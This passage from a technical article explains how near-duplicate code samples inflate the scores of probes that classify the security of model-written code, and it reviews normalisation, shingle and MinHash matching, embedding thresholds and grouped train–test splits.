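Of these experiments, the closest to a probe is in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026), which is about detecting hardcoded secrets, such as passwords or access keys written directly into a program. The classifiers used the 200 characters on each side of a suspected secret to predict whether it was real. In SecretBench, the standard dataset for the task, 69.3% of these surrounding passages were exact copies of others and 8.7% were near-duplicates.

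The team tested four classifiers on 23,352 samples in seven programming languages, under three conditions. The mixed condition kept every copy. The near-duplicate condition kept one sample from each set of exact copies but left in the near-duplicates. In the unique condition, the classifiers trained mainly on duplicated samples and were tested on samples with no copy or near-copy anywhere in the dataset. All scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC).

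| Classifier | Mixed | Near-duplicate | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen, with a small network | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM (an older neural network for sequences) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest (a vote among decision trees) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The setup in the second row is the closest to a probe. Soltaniani and Ghafari froze the weights of GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code. They averaged its vectors over all tokens to get 768 numbers per sample, and trained only a small network with three hidden layers on the result. The score fell by 0.14 between the mixed and unique conditions, twice as much as the fully retrained model's, so freezing the language model does not protect against leakage.

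Exact copies account for 0.11 of the 0.14 drop, but this proportion may be different for sampled code, which usually has more near-duplicates than exact copies. SecretBench has many more exact copies. The last part of the drop, from 0.81 to 0.78, may not be due only to near-duplicates, because the classifiers also had a different training set. The unique samples may also be harder to classify, since boilerplate is more likely to have copies than unusual code is.

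In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment, adding known amounts of leakage to a clean split of each of three vulnerability datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. They trained CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 60% of each dataset, kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and then trained five more versions with a growing share of the test set added to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test items raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost linearly with the leaked share.

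The formula in the previous section predicts a straight line. An increase of 0.08 to 0.11 at a share of 0.2 implies a difference of about 0.40 to 0.55 between seen and new items, though the formula applies only roughly because F1 is not an average over items. If the line held at the 70% assumed earlier for sampled code, F1 would be 0.28 to 0.39 too high. That estimate is probably too large for a probe, because the leaked items here were the test items themselves and CodeT5+ trained on them for ten passes, updating all its weights. For a probe on sampled code, most of the leaked items would be near-copies.

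Such leakage also seems to be common. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and judged that leakage was present or likely in 65% of them. But their definition is broad and includes cases where a language model may have been pretrained on a public test set, before any researcher split the data.

Removing copies does not stop the prompt leak, and a classifier that recognises a project can similarly exploit that project's usual label. For *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) collected 30,637 Java methods from more than 700 projects and trained the same four models on several kinds of split. One was random, another kept all of a project's methods on the same side, and others separated methods by date or by CWE family.

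Every model did worse on new projects than on the random split. UniXcoder's F1 fell from 0.446 to 0.298, GraphCodeBERT's from 0.343 to 0.256, DeepSeek-Coder's from 0.341 to 0.062, and CodeBERT's from 0.422 to zero. Szolnoki and Antal say this reproduces the gap of 15 to 40 points that Chakraborty and colleagues reported for C and C++. Only DeepSeek-Coder's loss of 28 points falls within that range. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT lost less, and CodeBERT lost slightly more.

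CodeBERT's zero also overstates the damage. The model labelled every method in the test set as safe because none of its scores reached the cut-off of 0.5. Only the cut-off was wrong, since the model still ranked methods in new projects as well as UniXcoder did. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.347, compared with 0.346 for UniXcoder. Reports of probe results often use AUC, which also depends only on order. A change of split should not cause this kind of collapse in AUC, but it could in accuracy or F1.

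JavaVulBench also has a deduplicated split, which should help to distinguish copying from familiarity with a project. Szolnoki and Antal report that it is currently equivalent to the random split because their filter uses a similarity threshold of 0.8. Taken at face value, this means that familiar libraries, naming habits or rates of vulnerability caused the gap between the random and project splits, rather than close copies. But the filter may have missed copies, since the dataset contains the patched version of each vulnerable method and many of these pairs should be more than 0.8 similar. New projects may also be harder to classify. The result is consistent with a prompt leak but does not prove one.

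### From trained models to probes

Probes on sampled code differ from the models in these experiments in two ways, which affect the inflation in opposite directions. A fully retrained model can change its internal vectors to memorise individual functions, while a linear probe can only weight the numbers it receives, which should reduce the inflation. The larger groups of duplicates in sampled code should increase it. A typical group in Allamanis's corpora had two members, so a random split had a fair chance of putting both on the same side. With 19 siblings per snippet, as in the worked example, the chance of them all landing on the same side is close to zero.

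The direct test would train one probe on activations from sampled code and score it under both a random split and a split by prompt. No such experiment seems to have been published for sampled or human-written code, although one could easily be in an appendix. Mehta's audit of the test-awareness probe comes close for ordinary text. Besides the repeated examples, Mehta found that for 676 of the 1,370 test examples, the training set contained a version of the same prompt with the framing switched from real to hypothetical or the reverse. But the audit compared the two splits using a classifier that used only the words, so the effect on the probe itself remains unmeasured.

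Other studies have compared splits for probes on text, with mixed results. Yen and Kirin's probes scored far below chance when partners with opposite labels fell on opposite sides of the split. Two studies of step-by-step reasoning, however, found almost no effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors planted in the reasoning of five models, and keeping all versions of a problem on one side of the split changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would repeat, bypass or correct a disturbance in its reasoning. Grouping by question changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task.

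The first of these probes was nearly perfect on problems it had not seen, so seeing them in training could hardly have raised its score. Recognising a problem probably also helped little, because the same problem could appear with and without a planted error. Neither condition is likely to hold for security in sampled code, where probes have scored well below perfect and many prompts produce samples that mostly share one label.

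*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a case closer to sampled code. Its control used two models fine-tuned on random portions of data. A probe should have found nothing of interest there, but its AUC was close to 1.0. The cause was duplicate and near-duplicate activations on both sides of the split, which arose because the study averaged activations over each response and many responses were short or followed a template. The same conditions hold when a model writes short, conventional functions and activations are averaged over the whole answer.

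## Finding near-duplicates by normalising the code

A builder can find many near-duplicates from the programs alone, before computing any activations. The basic method is to normalise each program, removing differences in details such as layout and variable names, and then look for programs that have become identical. The builder should use the normalised text only for this comparison and still give the language model and the static analyser the original program, because comments and names are tokens that affect the activations.

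Heavier normalisation finds more near-duplicates, but at some point it also merges secure programs with vulnerable ones. It is therefore best to work in steps, from light to aggressive, and to check what has merged after each:

1. Extract the code from the answer, leaving out any explanation around it.
2. Remove comments, blank lines and differences in spacing.
3. Run a formatter, which standardises line breaks, quotation marks and similar choices.
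4. Replace the names that the program itself defines with placeholders, numbered in order of appearance.
5. Replace literals, the numbers and strings written into the code, with a single placeholder.
6. Compare only the shape of the syntax tree, the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser builds from a program. This also drops the names of library functions.

After each step, the builder computes a hash of every program and reports how many distinct hashes remain. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and identical texts always have the same hash.

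Hashing the raw text finds few of the repeats in model-written code. For *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 757,186 runs of machine-learning programs written by AI agents. The agents rarely submitted identical text, and their repeated attempts usually differed only in comments or formatting. Ignoring those differences when removing duplicates left 602,741 runs, about a fifth fewer.

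Normalising can find few extra duplicates when the files were collected rather than sampled from a model. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a set of malicious add-ons for AI agents, exact matching removed 852 records, and standardising the spacing removed only 23 more. The lighter normalisation may be part of the reason, but people also tend to copy such files whole, whereas a model writes each answer afresh.

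### Details that affect the count

Extracting code from a model's answer needs a fixed rule, because the answer may contain several code blocks or break off mid-function. The code compared should be the code the analyser labelled. Only that code should be hashed, because a prompt stored with the program can hide copies, as the CWE tags did in VulRepair's data. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, hashes an instruction and its answer together by default.

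*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete method for sampled Python. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues parse each program into a syntax tree, replace the names of its variables, functions and arguments, write the tree out as text and hash it. If a program does not parse, they compare its tokens instead. Ko and colleagues use the raw bytes when Python cannot split a program into tokens, so such a program matches only its exact copies. If this happens to many samples, the dataset looks more varied than it is.

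Removing comments leaves Python docstrings in place, because Python treats these descriptions at the top of functions as strings. Models write a lot of docstrings, so normalisation needs a separate rule to handle them.

Formatters also leave some differences in place. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (Viszkok and Hegedűs, 2026) describes JsVul, a dataset of JavaScript and TypeScript functions. Viszkok and Hegedűs used one tool to standardise keywords and then formatted the code with Prettier. Prettier allows more than one layout for some code, so they also reprinted each function from its syntax tree.

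The two invented lookup functions from the first section show what renaming does. They remain different through the first three steps, because one uses `conn`, `name` and `cur` where the other uses `db`, `username` and `cursor`. After the fourth step, both become:

```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    v2 = v0.cursor()
    v2.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{v1}'")
    return v2.fetchone()
```

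A syntax tree distinguishes variables from other uses of the same name, which a plain search and replace cannot do. The second function has a variable called `cursor` and calls a method called `cursor`, and only the variable should change. The variable inside the query string also needs a new name, but the database column called `name` must keep its own. The secure version, which passes the user's name as a separate parameter, still has a different tree after renaming, so it does not merge with the other two.

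### Clone types

Researchers who study copied code sort matching programs into four clone types. As defined in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020), type 1 clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments. Type 2 clones may also differ in identifier names and literal values. Type 3 clones differ in whole statements, some of which may appear in only one of the programs. Type 4 clones do the same or a similar job with dissimilar syntax.

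The first three steps of the procedure find type 1 clones, and renaming and literal replacement find most type 2 clones. Comparing tree shapes finds the rest, because type 2 clones can also differ in the names of the library functions they call. Two type 2 clones can therefore differ in security. For example, one may hash passwords with MD5 and the other with a stronger function, or one may call `yaml.load` where the other calls `yaml.safe_load`.

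Definitions of type 2 clones also vary. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) mentions only identifiers in its definition, not literals. Readers of a dataset description therefore can't tell from "we removed type 2 clones" whether programs with different literals were merged. Listing the normalisation steps is clearer.

The survey calls types 3 and 4 fuzzy because researchers disagree about how similar two programs must be. One convention labels similarity from 0.9 up to 1 "very strongly type 3", 0.7 to 0.9 "strongly", 0.5 to 0.7 "moderately", and anything lower weak type 3 or type 4. Type 4 pairs are harder to identify because, as *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) notes, no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same thing. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a program's content, may catch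 some of these pairs.

The right normalisation step also depends on what the labels describe. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which model wrote a C program. Its dataset excludes only fully identical programs, because names, comments and layout are part of the style the classifiers had to recognise.

### Measuring inexact matches

Hashing misses two programs if one of them has an extra line. For such cases, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

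J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Allamanis compared files by their identifiers and literals. He counted two files as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8 for sets, which ignore repetition, and 0.7 for multisets, which count every occurrence. He based these thresholds on the defaults of the clone detector *SourcererCC* (2015) and on trials with C# files. He inspected 200 of the matched pairs by hand and found all were real duplicates, but this check could not reveal duplicates that the method had missed.

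His settings suit whole files better than short sampled functions. He left out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, and each lookup function above has about ten. The measure also treats renamed variables as new items. If each query string counts as one literal, the two functions share 3 of 12 distinct items (`cursor`, `execute` and `fetchone`), so their similarity is 0.25. Anyone using this measure on sampled code should first lower the minimum length and give variables standard names.

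Sets of single tokens also ignore order. An alternative is to compare *k*-token shingles, which are runs of *k* consecutive tokens. A 40-token function has 36 shingles of five tokens.

Suppose two 40-token functions have no repeated tokens and differ only in one token near the middle, where one calls `yaml.load` and the other `yaml.safe_load`. In older versions of Python's YAML library, `yaml.load` can build arbitrary objects from its input, which may let an attacker run code, while `yaml.safe_load` builds only plain data. The functions share 39 of 41 distinct tokens, a similarity of 0.95. The changed token occurs in five shingles of each function, so they share 31 of 41 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.76. With a threshold of 0.8, a builder who compares tokens merges the functions, while one who compares shingles keeps them separate.

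It would be wrong to conclude that shingles protect the security label. For two functions of *n* tokens that differ in one middle token, the similarity on *k*-token shingles is

J = (n − 2k + 1) / (n + 1)

With five-token shingles, the Jaccard similarity of two functions that differ by one token reaches 0.8 at 49 tokens, so a threshold of 0.8 would merge functions of that length or longer even if they differ in security. Raising the threshold to 0.95 only increases that length to 199 tokens.

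A harmless change, such as renaming a variable, can have a much larger effect. If the two 40-token functions differ only in the name of a variable that appears four times, well spaced out, 20 of the 36 shingles change and the similarity falls to 16/56, or 0.29, compared with 0.95 on single tokens. Shingles therefore work better after normalising variable names.

Published settings vary a good deal. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, lists those behind several large collections of training code, including The Stack and the data for a model called StarCoder. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, chose their own for VulSpot, a dataset of vulnerable functions and their repairs. Applied to the 40-token YAML example, these settings give different answers:

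| Setting | Items compared | Threshold | YAML pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Single tokens | 0.85 | 0.95, merged |
| Yang and colleagues, for code that does not parse | Single tokens | 0.92 | 0.95, merged |
| StarCoder and The Stack v2 | Five-token shingles | 0.7 | 0.76, merged |
| Ouchebara and Dupont | Five-token shingles | 0.8 | 0.76, separate |

A similarity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which units are compared. CuratorKIT's default is 0.85, the same as The Stack's, but CuratorKIT compares runs of three characters. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.95 and still identified 144,690 of 1,227,763 labelled warnings as duplicates. If single tokens were compared, even that threshold would merge the YAML pair, whose similarity would be 39/41, just above 0.95.

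### MinHash for large sets

The 2,400 snippets in the worked example form about 2.9 million pairs, few enough to compare directly, but a million snippets would form about 500 billion. For datasets that large, builders use MinHash to estimate Jaccard similarity from short signatures and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) to select which pairs to compare.

To make a signature, the software applies a hash function that turns each shingle of a program into a number, and keeps the smallest. Two programs have the same minimum exactly when the shingle with the smallest number across the two programs is in both. Every shingle is equally likely to be that one, so the chance of a match is the Jaccard similarity, J. Repeating this with *m* different hash functions gives a signature of *m* numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes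 a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/m), or about 0.035 for 128 functions and a similarity of 0.8.

LSH then cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two programs become candidates if they agree on every number in at least one band. For similarity *s*, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Ko and colleagues used 16 bands of 8 numbers to look for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. Under the formula, a pair at 0.9 is almost certain to become a candidate, while a pair at 0.8 has a 95% chance and a pair at 0.5 has a 6% chance. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a search with 17 bands of 15 numbers. That search uses about twice as many hash functions but would find only 46% of pairs at 0.8, even for the file types where one shared band is enough to make a pair a candidate. Longer bands make the search stricter, so a method description should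 give both the number of bands and their length.

Some pipelines treat the candidates as duplicates without another check. The SomaliWeb pipeline instead computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and counted only pairs at 0.8 or above as duplicates. This removes false matches but cannot recover duplicates that the candidate search missed. Ko and colleagues compared programs only within the same task and acknowledge that copies could remain across tasks. Two prompts in a security dataset may well elicit the same helper function, so the search should cover the whole dataset.

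Most tools finally join linked pairs into groups, which can chain dissimilar programs together, as in the JPlag clusters described earlier.

### When normalisation removes the evidence

For some weaknesses, the label depends on details that normalisation discards. A hard-coded credential is a literal, and replacing literals makes a real password look the same as a dummy value. Soltaniani and Ghafari searched for duplicates by comparing only the text around each suspected secret, so a real key and a placeholder in the same surroundings would count as exact copies. In the worked example, replacing literals would also merge some command injection samples with secure ones, because a vulnerable Python program may differ from its secure version only in having `shell=True` instead of `shell=False`. Dropping library names causes the same problem for weak cryptography and unsafe deserialisation. SQL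 injection is less affected because the secure version usually has a different structure.

Researchers who normalise code before giving it to a vulnerability detector also have to choose which details to remove. Groppe (2024), in *Variables are a Curse in Software Vulnerability Prediction*, removes literal values and turns both `char[8]` and `char[1024]` into `char[N]`, although the size of an array can determine whether copying text into it causes an overflow. Groppe suggests grouping sizes into ranges instead, but a range from 0 to 256 would still merge an array of 8 characters with one of 200. *RealVul* (2024) removes constant strings and renames variables, but keeps the names of user-defined functions because they indicate what the code does.

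For sampled code, a workable rule is to rename a function only if the snippet contains its definition. The function's body can then still be compared, whereas a library function can be identified only by its name. For known pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, *Learning from What We Know* (2020) replaces names in the vulnerable version first and reuses the same placeholders in the repaired version. If the repair calls a different function, that function gets a new placeholder, so the two versions still differ. If each version were numbered separately, both calls might get the same placeholder.

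We can detect lost evidence by counting, after each step, how many groups contain both secure and vulnerable snippets. Here are invented counts for the worked example:

| After this step | Distinct snippets | Groups with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 2,050 | 0 |
| Comments and spacing removed | 1,640 | 2 |
| Formatting | 1,590 | 2 |
| Local names replaced | 1,010 | 4 |
| Literals replaced | 930 | 37 |
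| Tree shape only | 760 | 112 |

Renaming reduces the count by 580 and adds only two mixed groups, so it mostly merges secure programs with secure ones and insecure with insecure. Replacing literals as well reduces the count by only 80 more but adds 33 mixed groups. A builder with these results should stop at renaming when deciding which snippets are repeats. Counting the mixed groups by CWE would show whether one weakness causes most of the increase. If so, the builder could keep literals for that weakness alone.

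### Minimal pairs and labelling errors

A group that mixes secure and vulnerable labels may contain a wrong label or a minimal pair, which is a secure and a vulnerable snippet that differ only in the few tokens that decide security. To tell these cases apart, one can compare the snippets after only the lightest normalisation step and see what still differs.

If two snippets are identical after comments and spacing are removed, the remaining code is not the reason their labels differ. Ouchebara and Dupont flagged 4,682 such rows among 503,332 functions after removing only differences in whitespace. The typical causes were repairs that developers later reversed and vulnerable functions that someone copied elsewhere and never fixed. Li and colleagues found 973 pairs whose vulnerable version was identical to the repaired version in another pair. Sampled code has no project history, so the more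 likely causes are an unstable test or a comment that affects the analyser. For instance, Semgrep skips lines marked with the comment `nosemgrep`.

Viszkok and Hegedűs used this kind of comparison to correct labels. They had marked a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed any of its lines, even if only the layout changed. Standardising the syntax and format reduced the number of functions marked vulnerable from 10,440 to 9,632. They then relabelled any remaining function that was identical to its repaired version.

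If the snippets differ in more than the suspected token, the builder can change only that token in the secure snippet and run the analyser again. Suppose the secure snippet calls `yaml.safe_load`, while its sibling calls `yaml.load` and has an extra logging line. If replacing `safe_load` with `load` changes the label, that token determines the label, at least under the analyser's rules. If the snippets differ only in that token, the change just recreates the other snippet, so the builder needs a security test or a human reader to check that the analyser is right.

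Deduplication can easily break up minimal pairs, because duplicate detectors are good at finding them. In VulSpot, a repaired function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements. When Ouchebara and Dupont split the C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, and 50% had their own repaired version there. So most of the vulnerable test functions with a near-duplicate in training had one with the opposite label.

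A routine that keeps one program per group would delete half of each minimal pair, and the choice of which half is often arbitrary. Chopra found that the deduplication script released by BigCode, the project behind The Stack, keeps whichever member comes first in its input. If a builder's file lists vulnerable programs first, every mixed group loses its secure members. Ko and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping one copy of a program for each outcome it had produced. A builder of sampled code can do the same with labels, merging only copies that have the same label, as long as both halves of a minimal pair stay on the same side of the split.

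## Finding near-duplicates by embeddings, and what to do with each group

Text matching works when copies keep roughly the same tokens in the same order. But a model that answers a prompt twenty times will sometimes write one solution in several forms. It may swap two independent statements, merge a helper function into its caller, or use a list comprehension instead of a loop. Here are two invented siblings that ping a list of machines:

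```python
def ping_all(hosts):
    results = []
    for host in hosts:
        results.append(os.system("ping -c 1 " + host))
    return results

def ping_all(hosts):
    return [os.system(f"ping -c 1 {h}") for h in hosts]
```

Both samples paste a host name into a shell command, so both are open to command injection. With each string counted as one token, their Jaccard similarity on five-token shingles is only about 0.05, even after names are standardised. Yet a probe trained on one would probably classify the other easily.

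Embeddings can catch such pairs. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a snippet, and snippets with similar content tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embedding vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The dataset builder embeds every snippet, computes the cosine similarity of each pair, links the pairs above a threshold, and treats each connected set of snippets as a group.

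Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of semantic deduplication for web-scale training data in *SemDeDup*. For text, they used a small language model's last-layer activation at the last token of each document as its embedding. Comparing all pairs would have taken too long, so they sorted the embeddings into 11,000 clusters, compared documents only within a cluster, and kept one document from each set of duplicates. NVIDIA documents the same steps for its current data-preparation software. The worked example has only 2,400 snippets, so it doesn't need the clustering step, and skipping it avoids missing duplicate pairs that fall into different clusters.

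Abbas and colleagues wanted to make training more efficient, so some of their choices don't suit a probe dataset. They set the threshold to reach a desired dataset size, not to separate duplicates from non-duplicates. In their image experiments, the choice of which copy to keep made little difference, but in a security dataset the copies may have different labels. Their method also merged web pages that differed only in a few words, such as a place name. In code, a difference that small, such as adding `shell=True`, could determine whether a sample is vulnerable.

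### How accurate code embeddings are

Published accuracy figures mostly concern type 4 clones, programs that do the same job with different code. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) compares an existing method of training CodeBERT to embed code, which learns from both clones and non-clones, with a new one that learns only from clones. It tests both on GPTCloneBench, which covers four languages, and on Kamino, a set of 78,771 Python pairs. Kamino more closely resembles sampled code because several language models wrote its programs for the same tasks.

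| Test data | F1, trained on clones and non-clones | Best cosine threshold for that method | F1, trained on clones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Java | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Python | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Kamino (Python) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Marchezan and colleagues report each method at the threshold that gave its best result. They also asked language models directly whether two programs were clones. On GPTCloneBench, at least 99% of the pairs that DeepSeek-R1 labeled as clones were clones, but it found only 56% of the clones in C and 82% in C#. A model like this may be more useful for checking candidate pairs than for finding them.

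Even a perfect type 4 detector would not single out near-duplicates in sampled code. All working answers to a prompt do the same job, so they are type 4 clones whether or not they are secure, and the detector would put all 20 siblings in one group. The builder therefore usually needs a stricter threshold than the one that works best for clone detection.

### An independent model or the probed model's own activations

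The builder can compute cosine similarities between the probed model's activations instead of using a separate embedding model. The two methods are technically similar. For example, Jina Code Embeddings, which *Not Just Any Example* (2026) uses to compare security fixes, also takes its vector from a network's activation at the final token.

The argument for computing embeddings with the probed model is that the probe takes that model's activations as input. Two snippets with similar activations can therefore cause leakage between the training and test sets even if their text differs, and a separate embedding model might miss some of these pairs.

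The drawback of grouping by activations is that the groups depend on the layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this method could produce 32 different splits, and a difference in score between two layers might come from their different test sets. Comparing two language models would have the same problem. Activations recorded while a model answers also reflect the prompt, so answers to the same prompt may look alike even when their code differs a lot.

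A reasonable compromise is to form the groups with an independent model, fix one split, and use it for every layer. The builder can then centre each layer's activations as the probe does and check for test activations unusually close to a training activation. If there are many, the builder should merge the groups involved and make a new split for all layers.

### Secure and vulnerable twins

Embeddings are poor at separating a vulnerable program from its repaired version. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, embedded 3,789 such pairs from PrimeVul with five code models. The average cosine similarity between the two programs in a pair ranged from 0.977 to 0.999 across the models. With any of the five, a threshold of 0.95 would merge most of the pairs.

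Part of this similarity comes from the embedding model, because some models give almost any two programs a high cosine. CodeBERT produced the 0.999 average, and *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) reports that the model gave no pair of functions a similarity below 0.9. Subtracting the dataset's average embedding from every vector before computing cosines should spread the values out. Length limits can also make twins look identical. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) notes that CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so a repair after that point does not change the embedding.

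A probe may still separate twins whose cosine is near 1. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.999 are √(2 × 0.001), or about 0.045, apart. The cosine treats all directions equally, but a probe can put a large weight on the direction in which the twins differ.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, trained linear probes on the activations of six open models, averaged over each function. The probes scored the vulnerable version above its repaired twin in 81–82% of pairs. When the twins were matched for length, the probes did so in 78% of pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only weighted token counts. Token counts therefore capture some of the difference between twins, but the probes captured more.

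The two snippets in a minimal pair tend to have similar embeddings, so they often land in the same near-duplicate group. Keeping only one snippet per group would split them up. Assigning each whole group to either train or test keeps these pairs together.

Vulnerability researchers have ways to distinguish a vulnerable function from its nearly identical repaired version. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a search for copies of known vulnerable functions that compares each candidate with both versions. *PatchCon* (2026) describes training a model to separate the two versions. A model trained that way is a poor choice for making a train–test split because it may separate near-copies that should stay together.

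### Chains and thresholds

Linking snippets by cosine similarity can also chain unlike ones into the same group. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If snippets A and B have a cosine of 0.95, and so do B and C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 0.80. After five such links, the angle between the first and last snippets can exceed 90 degrees, so they may have nothing in common.

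Allamanis accepted chaining to speed up his search and found that it did not hurt accuracy. But his groups typically had two files, too few to form a chain. With 20 siblings per prompt, chains can grow much longer.

The builder can prevent chains by requiring every pair within a group to exceed the threshold. This is sensible before deleting anything but riskier before splitting, because breaking a chain puts some close pairs in different groups, which may then land on opposite sides of the split. Simple linking is safer for splitting, unless one chain contains so much of the dataset that no usable test set remains. The builder can check for this by looking at the size of the largest group, and raising the threshold will usually break that group up.

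No single threshold suits every language or embedding model. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as a typical fixed value for semantic deduplication. In the clone-detection results above, the best threshold for one method was 0.55 in C# and 0.90 in C. Using the C threshold on C# would probably miss many clones, and using the C# threshold on C would merge unrelated programs.

Embedding models also give similarity scores in different ranges. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports that, on one test set, the similarity between search queries and irrelevant code averaged about 2 out of 100 for Nomic-embed-code and 38 for Voyage-code-3.

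Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, searched 184 functions for pairs that could replace each other on different hardware. For each of eight embedding models, they chose the highest similarity threshold that kept every pair that passed their automatic compatibility checks, without using hand labels. The thresholds ranged from 0.528 to 0.915. The least similar passing pair determines each threshold, so one unusual pair can lower it a lot.

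They also inspected 40 of the pairs that their checks had rejected. Twelve had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 but were incompatible. In one of these pairs, one function reads an analogue input and the other drives an LED and buzzer. The embedded text included comments and a project description, which may have raised some scores.

### Calibrating on labelled pairs

The more reliable method is to label a sample of pairs by hand and choose the threshold from the labels. The builder first writes down what counts as a near-duplicate, for example "same statements and library calls, apart from order, names and equivalent syntax". The labellers should see each pair's code without its cosine similarity or security labels.

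A random sample of all pairs would contain very few duplicates. It is better to divide the pairs into bands by cosine, label the same number in each band, and scale the results up to the size of the band. The Python half of the worked example has 60 prompts with 190 sibling pairs each, or 11,400 pairs. Here are invented results from labelling 50 pairs per band:

| Cosine | Pairs | Duplicates among 50 labelled | Estimated duplicates |
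|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 3,000 | 48 | 2,880 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,400 | 35 | 1,680 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 15 | 600 |
| Below 0.85 | 4,000 | 2 | 160 |

An estimated 5,320 pairs are duplicates. At a threshold of 0.90, the method links 5,400 pairs, of which about 4,560 are duplicates. Precision is 4,560/5,400, or 0.84, and recall is 4,560/5,320, or 0.86. Raising the threshold to 0.95 gives a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.54, while lowering it to 0.85 gives a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97.

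Precision matters more when deleting copies, because each false match may remove a distinct program. Recall matters more for a grouped split, because a missed duplicate can put copies in both train and test, while a false match only keeps two snippets together unnecessarily. With these results, a similarity threshold of 0.95 would suit deletion and 0.85 would suit grouping.

The lowest band needs the most care because finding 2 duplicates in 50 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. That would be some 550 missed duplicates, which would lower recall at the 0.90 threshold to 0.80. The builder should also repeat the exercise for each language and for pairs from different prompts. The Python half has about 708,000 cross-prompt pairs, so even a tiny duplicate rate would mean many duplicates.

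### Keep one, down-weight, or keep together

Suppose that the 20 answers to one test prompt consist of 12 near-copies of a vulnerable program, 5 near-copies of a secure program and 3 other secure programs. Suppose also that the probe misclassifies the 12 and gets the rest right. The builder can keep one copy from each group, give each copy less weight, or keep every copy and put the whole group on one side of the split:

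| Choice | Snippets kept | Vulnerable share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one per group | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Weight each copy by 1/group size | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Keep all, on one side | 20 | 60% | 40% |

The accuracies differ because keeping one copy of each program weights all distinct programs equally, while keeping every copy weights each program by how often the model writes it. The first accuracy therefore estimates how well the probe does on distinct programs, and the second how well it does on the model's usual output. Deletion also changes the class balance whenever programs with one label repeat more than those with the other. Here, a prompt that usually yields vulnerable code is left with mostly secure samples. If the builder balances the classes, they should therefore do so after removing duplicates.

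Deletion is simple and prevents the copies it finds from leaking, but it discards real variation between copies. *CuraWeb* uses a weighted vote between 0.90 and 1.00 instead of a fixed cut-off to avoid removing too much near the boundary.

Removing duplicates from the training data can help or hurt. When Allamanis did so and tested on deduplicated code, code2vec's F1 score rose by 1.3 percentage points, but JsNice's accuracy fell by 5 points. He suggests that JsNice did worse because it had less training data.

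Weighting avoids that loss. Allamanis proposes giving each of *c* copies a weight of 1/*c*, both in training and in the test score, so that a group counts as much as a single program. For AUC, each pair of a vulnerable and a secure snippet counts in proportion to the product of their weights. However, weighting does not stop leakage. If 11 of the 12 vulnerable copies are in training and one is in the test set, the probe is still trained on copies of the test program.

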